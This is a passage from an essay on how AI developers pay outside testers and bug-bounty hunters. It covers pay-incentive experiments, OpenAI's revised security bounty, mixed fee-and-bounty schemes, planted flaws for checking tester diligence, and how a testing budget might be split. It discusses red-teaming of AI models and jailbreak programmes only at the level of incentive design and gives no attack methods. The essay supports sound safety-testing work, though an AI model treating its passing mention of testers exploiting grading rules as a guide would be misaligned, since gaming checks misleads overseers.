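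Free access creates a conflict of interest. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, the head of METR, writes that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gives free access as an example. Several companies let METR use their models for general research as well as for specific evaluations, so a harsh report could put both kinds of access at risk. Barnes also said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now says it can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies, but it still makes "significant" use of free tokens.

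Having to get approval before publishing doesn't seem to be enough to explain the Sora testers' revolt, because several of OpenAI's outside assessors have published under the same condition. Testers' reactions probably depend on whether they believe the company is checking for confidential details or choosing what they say.

The comparison is weaker evidence about pay than it first appears, because the Spanish researchers and METR's staff were not paid by OpenAI but had other salaries, from university posts and donor funding respectively. Many of the artists would have had to earn their living from their art or from other work. Access alone may be enough for people whose salaries already cover the testing, but much less attractive to freelancers, so a programme that offers nothing else will tend to attract testers from universities and non-profits. This is a loss if the people most likely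 to notice a failure are self-employed.

### Would a small fee have helped?

Responding to complaints about unpaid work with a small payment may be worse than paying nothing. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports two experiments in which people who could earn money performed better when the rate was higher, but people on a low rate did worse than people who were offered no money.

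*Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), the working paper behind the article, lists every result. In the first experiment, 160 students at the University of Haifa spent 45 minutes on a 50-question quiz, most of which depended more on effort than knowledge. Every student got 60 shekels (about $17) for coming. The researchers then divided them into four groups of 40 and offered each group a different rate per correct answer. The lowest rate above zero was a tenth of a shekel (about three US cents).

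In the second experiment, high-school students collected for charity door to door in pairs, with 30 pairs in each group. Some only heard a talk about the importance of the cause, while others were also promised 1% or 10% of what they collected.

| Experiment | Offer | Average result | Did nothing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | No extra pay | 28.4 correct answers | 4 of 40 students |
| Quiz | 0.1 shekels per answer | 23.1 | 8 of 40 |
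| Quiz | 1 shekel per answer | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| Quiz | 3 shekels per answer | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |
| Charity | No pay | 238.67 shekels collected | 3 of 30 pairs |
| Charity | 1% of the collection | 153.67 | 9 of 30 |
| Charity | 10% of the collection | 219.33 | 2 of 30 |

("Did nothing" means no correct answers in the quiz and no money collected for the charity.)

Much of the harm from the lowest pay rate came from students who gave up. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the gap shrank to 2.4 answers (33.1 with no extra pay, 30.7 at the lowest rate), which could easily be chance. Some of these students seem to have decided that the job wasn't worth doing, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor does worse with a small bonus only by working on the wrong things.

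The charity result is more relevant to people who test AI models as a public service. A 10% commission raised no more than an appeal to the cause had, so the commission only made up for the motivation it had apparently displaced.

People who set the pay don't expect any of this. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers, who would receive one shekel for each correct answer by a quiz-taker. Each employer could pay the quiz-taker a tenth of a shekel per correct answer or pay nothing, and 46 (87%) chose to pay. Based on the averages above, that choice cut an employer's expected earnings from 28.4 shekels to 20.8.

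### How much weight the experiments can bear

The evidence that small payments do harm is well known but not strong. If small payments made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the quiz would still turn up about 9% of the time, and one as large as the charity gap about 10% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The evidence that paying one shekel works better than paying a tenth of a shekel is much stronger.

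Individual differences were also larger than the effect of pay. In a re-analysis quoted by Decision Science News, the median scores at any two pay rates differed by at most 13 correct answers. Scores in the middle half of the one-shekel group also spanned 13, and the best and worst students on the same high rate differed by 34. For a developer, choosing the right testers could easily matter more than choosing the right fee.

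Later work by one of the same economists is more reassuring about generous pay. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) found that strong financial incentives didn't crowd out people's own motivation, though they could lead people who were already very keen to put in too much effort.

In another well-known study, *Effort for Payment* (2004), Heyman and Ariely argued that people respond to the size of a cash reward but hardly notice the value of a gift. If so, testers might work happily for free access without asking what it was worth, and start calculating once a developer offered them money. But Bauer and Ariely (2021), in *Expression of Concern*, warned readers about the paper's statistics because nobody could find the original data to check them. FORRT's *Effort for Payment*, an entry in a register of replications, describes a later attempt with 3,302 people. They were more sensitive to the value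 of cash than to the value of goods, as the original paper claimed, but the value of the goods mattered too. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that testers will ignore what their access is worth.

Even the quiz students with no extra pay got about $17 for coming, so the experiment compared a stipend with a stipend plus a tiny bounty. It also didn't test the comparison that matters most for early access, between a small stipend and nothing. Gneezy and Rustichini note that in earlier psychological studies, rewards reduced people's interest in a task only when the amount depended on performance. On that evidence, offering unpaid testers $2 per bug would be riskier than giving each of them a modest flat fee.

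Whether a payment is too small probably depends on what testers compare it with. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that even a sum that isn't tiny can seem insulting next to the other things at stake. Their example is a professor who gets an extra $200 a month in exchange for a smaller office and might have preferred no compensation at all. The Sora protesters reacted to the film competition in much the same way. Prizes of around $1,500 are far above three cents, but the artists compared the rewards with the publicity OpenAI would get and the company's $150 billion valuation. A token fee would have prompted the same comparison.

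Paying the artists a fee might have worked better. At $100 an hour, ten hours of specified testing by each of 300 artists would have cost OpenAI $300,000, a tenth of what it put into Sora Selects. The company could then have told the artists what to test, including misuse they otherwise had no reason to look for. A fee would also have addressed the complaint about unpaid work. But it would not have changed the approval of videos, and it could have made the charge of art washing harder to rebut, because OpenAI would have been advertising Sora with praise from artists it had paid.

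## How can forms of pay be combined?

A developer can combine an hourly rate with a bounty by paying testers a base amount for their work and a bonus for the results it most wants. The base amount protects testers from an unpaid week, since a bounty alone pays most of them nothing. The bonus gives them a reason to look for one kind of failure over another, which an hourly rate alone does not.

In the worked example, a 40-hour search for a severe failure succeeds 5% of the time, so a bounty has to be $80,000 to match $100 an hour. If the developer instead pays $60 an hour plus a $32,000 bonus for success, the tester still averages $4,000 a week but never earns less than $2,400. The variance of weekly pay is proportional to the square of the bonus, so it is 84% lower than with the bounty alone.

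The smaller bonus still gives testers a reason to look for severe failures. A tester who spends the week on easy failures earns only the $2,400 base, $1,600 less than the average pay for a week spent looking for severe ones. A bonus of about $1,333 per novel finding would make looking for novel failures pay equally well on average.

Coverage remains a problem because a tester who spends an hour on a dull part of the developer's list earns $60 but gives up $40 in expected bonuses. The developer could reserve most of the week for assigned work, but testers would have a reason to rush through it. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for coverage directly.

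### Paying for logs, novelty and duplicates

To pay for coverage, a developer needs something it can check, such as a complete log of the attempts in an assigned area. In the example, paying $1,600 for a satisfactory log of a week's work would offset the incentive created by the bonuses. The developer should pay this whether or not the log contains a failure. If it paid only for logs with no failures, a tester who found a failure worth $200 would earn more by leaving it out.

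Logs are easy to pad because an AI tool can write hundreds of varied attempts in minutes. Rerunning a sample of the attempts won't show whether they were any good.

A developer can reward novelty by adding a fixed bonus to the basic reward or by multiplying it. A fixed $1,000 bonus is the same whether a tester finds a new way to make a shopkeeping model sign off with an odd emoji or a new way to make it leak customers' addresses. A multiplier of 1.5 adds $100 to a $200 reward and $10,000 to a $20,000 one, so it favours findings that are both novel and severe. Someone still has to decide what is new, as with judged novelty prizes, but a tester whose finding turns out to be known keeps the basic reward.

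Splitting the reward between testers who report the same failure reduces what a tester loses by coming second. If two testers report it within a week, each could get $5,000 instead of the first getting $10,000. Equally fast testers earn the same on average either way, but sharing lets them spend another day checking how far the failure extends without risking the whole reward. However, a tester could cheat by reporting the failure again from a second account, which would raise their share to two-thirds, or $6,667, so the developer would have to check identities.

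### OpenAI's November 2026 security bounty

OpenAI combined several of these parts when it revised its security bounty in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, Codex or the service that lets other software use OpenAI's models, now earns a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional critical flaw can earn up to $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

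OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had already announced the $100,000 maximum in March 2025, up from $20,000. The larger change in 2026 was to ordinary rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Few hunters can expect to find an exceptional flaw, so this probably affects more people's decisions than the maximum does. The severity levels encourage hunters to pass over minor flaws, and the higher rewards for core products encourage them to work where a flaw would affect the most people. The second incentive is probably the more reliable, because Wang and colleagues found evidence from Google that hunters move towards the best-paid products.

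A multiplier for high-quality reports encourages hunters to develop their findings into reliable demonstrations. OpenAI wants these because they help engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could exploit it and judge the damage. A bonus for proof is safer than a strict requirement. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that when GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed the reports without payment. They wanted proof that the keys could do damage, which would have required an actual attack.

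Short campaigns, each with its own bonus pool, reward people for testing newly launched features. OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, offering extra money until 30 April for flaws in access controls, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that a hunter's chance of finding another bug in the same programme drops quickly, so hunters tend to move to newly launched ones. A campaign gives them something new to attack within OpenAI's programme, but older features get less attention while it runs.

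The loyalty scheme also discourages hunters from leaving. It has five levels, with larger bonuses at higher ones, so a hunter who leaves gives up a better rate. Experienced hunters also know the product, which should help them find flaws that a newcomer would miss. But a newcomer earns less for an identical finding, and at Google some of the most productive hunters after the 2024 increase were newcomers. If moving up depends more on the number of accepted reports than on their severity, hunters can reach higher levels by collecting easy findings.

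OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had received but not yet rewarded. For bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, it promised to pay the difference between the old and new rates. Without such a rule, anyone who expects rewards to rise has a reason to delay reporting a flaw, leaving it open in the meantime. Doing this once only partly removes that reason, because bounty hunters can't be sure OpenAI will do it again, so a standing promise would be better.

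As with OpenAI's first bug bounty, none of this money is for ordinary model misbehaviour, such as ChatGPT giving someone dangerous instructions. In the rules of its separate Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI tells anyone who gains access to data or functions beyond their permissions to report it to the security programme instead.

Campaigns and back-payment would be easy to apply to model failures. The severity levels would be harder to apply, because the severity of a failure is harder to judge in a model than in software.

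OpenAI also uses different arrangements for different people. In the same month, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would work with its own staff to attack its systems using its models. Staff and contractors can search wherever OpenAI asks them to, and the bounty can reward people who find what they miss. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers.

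### Planted flaws

When real flaws are rare, a good tester and a lazy one will both usually report nothing. A developer can tell them apart by planting a flaw before the search begins. If a tester misses a planted flaw that a careful search would normally find, their failure to report real flaws is weak evidence that there are none.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting flaws mainly to persuade more people to search. It extends the earlier *Crowdsearch* model, in which people decide only whether a search is worth the effort, by allowing for the possibility that a flaw doesn't exist. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding a given flaw, and if several people find it, one of them is chosen at random to receive the prize. People in the model don't mind risk. The developer can promise only a limited total in prizes and values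 a planted flaw only as an incentive.

The main result is that the developer needs to plant only one flaw. A prize for a real flaw attracts few people if the flaw may not exist or is very hard to find. The same prize for an easy planted flaw attracts more, because someone is almost certain to win it. Splitting the money for planted flaws among several of different difficulty would be wasteful, because putting it all on the easiest one would always attract more people.

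In one of their examples, scaled here into dollars, the developer invites two people whose search costs are between $0 and $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, anyone who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding the flaw is worth $20,000 to the developer, and the developer can promise $5,000 in prizes.

| | Without a planted flaw | With one |
|---|---|---|
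| Chance that each person searches | 12% | 22% |
| Chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Expected prizes paid | $290 | $990 |
| Developer's expected gain after prizes | $880 | $1,110 |

The developer pays out more than three times as much, mostly for a flaw it already knew about, but is still better off. If its prize budget were above about $9,400, it would gain nothing from planting a flaw, because a prize for the real one would attract enough people. Gersbach and colleagues also find that planting flaws to attract searchers is more useful when real flaws are valuable or likely to exist, since extra searchers are then worth more. Planting flaws to check diligence is most useful when real flaws are rare.

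The two uses also require different flaws. In the model, anyone who searches for the planted flaw also searches for the real ones, but a real tester could find an easy planted flaw in an hour, collect the prize and stop. To measure diligence, a developer needs planted flaws about as hard to find as the failures it worries about.

Suppose a developer plants three flaws in a model, and a diligent tester has a 60% chance of finding each in a week. That tester would miss all three only 6% of the time, so a tester who finds none has probably not done a week's work. If the developer pays $1,000 for each planted flaw found, the diligent tester earns $1,800 on average, even if the model has no real flaws. Planting flaws fills a gap in the re-checks that worked on Gujarat's pollution auditors, because the developer knows there is something to find.

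Testers may reasonably doubt that the developer planted anything, or suspect that it will relabel a real flaw as planted to pay less. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the developer publish a cryptographic commitment before the search. Nobody can read the commitment until the developer opens it at the end, and the developer can't change its contents in the meantime. A notary's statement would do much the same. A more advanced method, the zero-knowledge proof, would let testers confirm at the start that a planted flaw exists without learning where it is, but this is still hard to do for practical software.

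Planted flaws could also help with triage, because the developer could start with reports from people who have found one. They could revive interest in an old programme too. Gersbach and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of finding bugs is inversely proportional to a programme's age raised to the power 0.4. At that rate, the chance in week 32 is a quarter of what it was in week one.

The paper is about software, where an engineer can insert a bug into the code. A chatbot developer might instead switch off one filter in the test version, using a harmless topic as a stand-in for a dangerous one. But a missing filter may be easier or harder to notice than the weaknesses that arise in training, so the check could reward the wrong skill. Testers who know that some flaws are planted may also start looking for whatever seems artificial. If a planted flaw pays as much as a real one of the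 same apparent severity, testers at least have no reason to prefer planted flaws.

### Splitting a budget of $100,000

Suppose a developer has $100,000 and a list of 20 areas to test, such as fraud, medical advice and answers in less common languages. An expert paid $100 an hour needs 40 hours to work through an area and log the results, so each area costs $4,000. A severity bounty pays $40,000 per severe finding, and hunters concentrate on the five areas where they think one is most likely. A novelty prize goes to the best failures of a kind that isn't on the list.

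Suppose also that bounties and prizes attract people until average pay falls to $50 an hour, well above the $15 to $20 an hour that Anthropic's first two jailbreak programmes averaged. As before, a severe finding takes 800 hours of searching on average. Every $40,000 in bounties therefore attracts 800 hours of searching and produces one severe finding on average, and a $20,000 novelty prize attracts 400 hours.

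| Hourly experts | Severity bounty | Novelty prize | What people search | What they leave unsearched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $0 | All 20 areas, with 200 hours left for follow-up | Failures outside the list, and severe ones that take hundreds of hours to find |
| $0 | $100,000 | $0 | Five areas, for 2,000 hours | 15 areas, and failures outside the list |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 15 areas by experts and five by hunters | Failures outside the list |
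| $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | All 20 areas, and 400 hours outside the list | Severe failures that take hundreds of hours to find |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | Ten areas by experts, five by hunters, and 400 hours outside the list | Five areas |

Closing every gap would cost $120,000. The mixed splits close as many gaps as they do only because the experts work in areas that the hunters ignore. If the developer sent the experts to the five areas it considered most dangerous, they would duplicate the hunters' work.

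The last split is probably the best for a general test, because the developer knows which five areas it has skipped. It can list them in its safety report, test them next time, and avoid skipping areas where a failure would do the most harm. With the $60,000 and $40,000 split, nobody knows what was left untested. A developer that has to show a regulator that it tested everything on an agreed list might still reasonably choose the $80,000 and $20,000 split.

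The amounts in the bounty column are averages. In 800 hours of searching, there is a 36% chance that nobody finds a severe failure and the developer keeps its $40,000. It could then spend half of that on the five missing areas. There is also a 26% chance of two or more severe findings, which would cost at least $80,000. To cover this, the developer must either hold a reserve or pay only for the first severe finding. Paying only for the first would cut the hunters' average pay to about $32 an hour and attract fewer of them.

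### Objections to mixed schemes

A pay scheme with many parts takes time to understand, which may put people off. Oyama and colleagues model a related problem, the burden of rules that bounty platforms use to deter worthless reports. Cantina, for example, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until one of their reports earns a payment. Such rules burden honest hunters but not attackers, who never use the platform.

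In the paper's main example, which uses illustrative numbers, a heavier burden cuts the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9 and their total effort by 60%. Attackers then reach more of the severe flaws first. The developer saves money on triage and may still come out ahead if checking reports is expensive enough, but the companies that would lose most from a breach are the least likely to gain. The damage is also easy to overlook, because the remaining hunters face fewer rivals and each succeeds more often, even though the search as a whole gets worse.

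The model leaves out worthless reports, which are the reason for the rules, so it probably overstates the harm the rules do. But a reward formula that takes an afternoon to work out would burden honest hunters in the same way. The developer can do most of that work for them. OpenAI published sample calculations with its new rates, so hunters can see roughly what a finding would earn. Back-payment and loyalty bonuses add little to the burden, because hunters don't have to understand them to decide where to search.

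Severity levels also cause disputes. Under OpenAI's scheme, a hunter who persuades a reviewer that a critical flaw is exceptional could gain $70,000, equal to 700 hours of work at $100 an hour, which is a strong incentive to argue. Smaller steps between levels would leave less to gain from each argument. A developer can also name the qualifying outcomes in advance, such as reading another user's files, so that disputes are about whether something happened rather than how bad it was. An outside arbitrator could settle the remaining cases, but the cost only makes sense for large rewards.

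Reviewers' mistakes affect even people who never complain. Oyama and colleagues point out that the chance of a wrongful rejection makes taking part less worthwhile, so a programme with a reputation for underpaying will lose hunters before they submit anything.

The main objection to letting developers decide rewards case by case is that a developer sets the amount after it has read the report and can fix the flaw, so the hunter has no bargaining power left. An offer of "up to $100,000" commits the developer to very little. However, a developer can't write an exact price list for failures it hasn't imagined, and people tend to exploit exact rules, as the testers who attacked Anthropic's grading checklist did. A guaranteed minimum for each severity level would solve much of the problem, because the developer could then use its judgement only to pay more. Publishing past awards with short reasons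 would also help, since hunters could see whether anyone ever gets the maximum.
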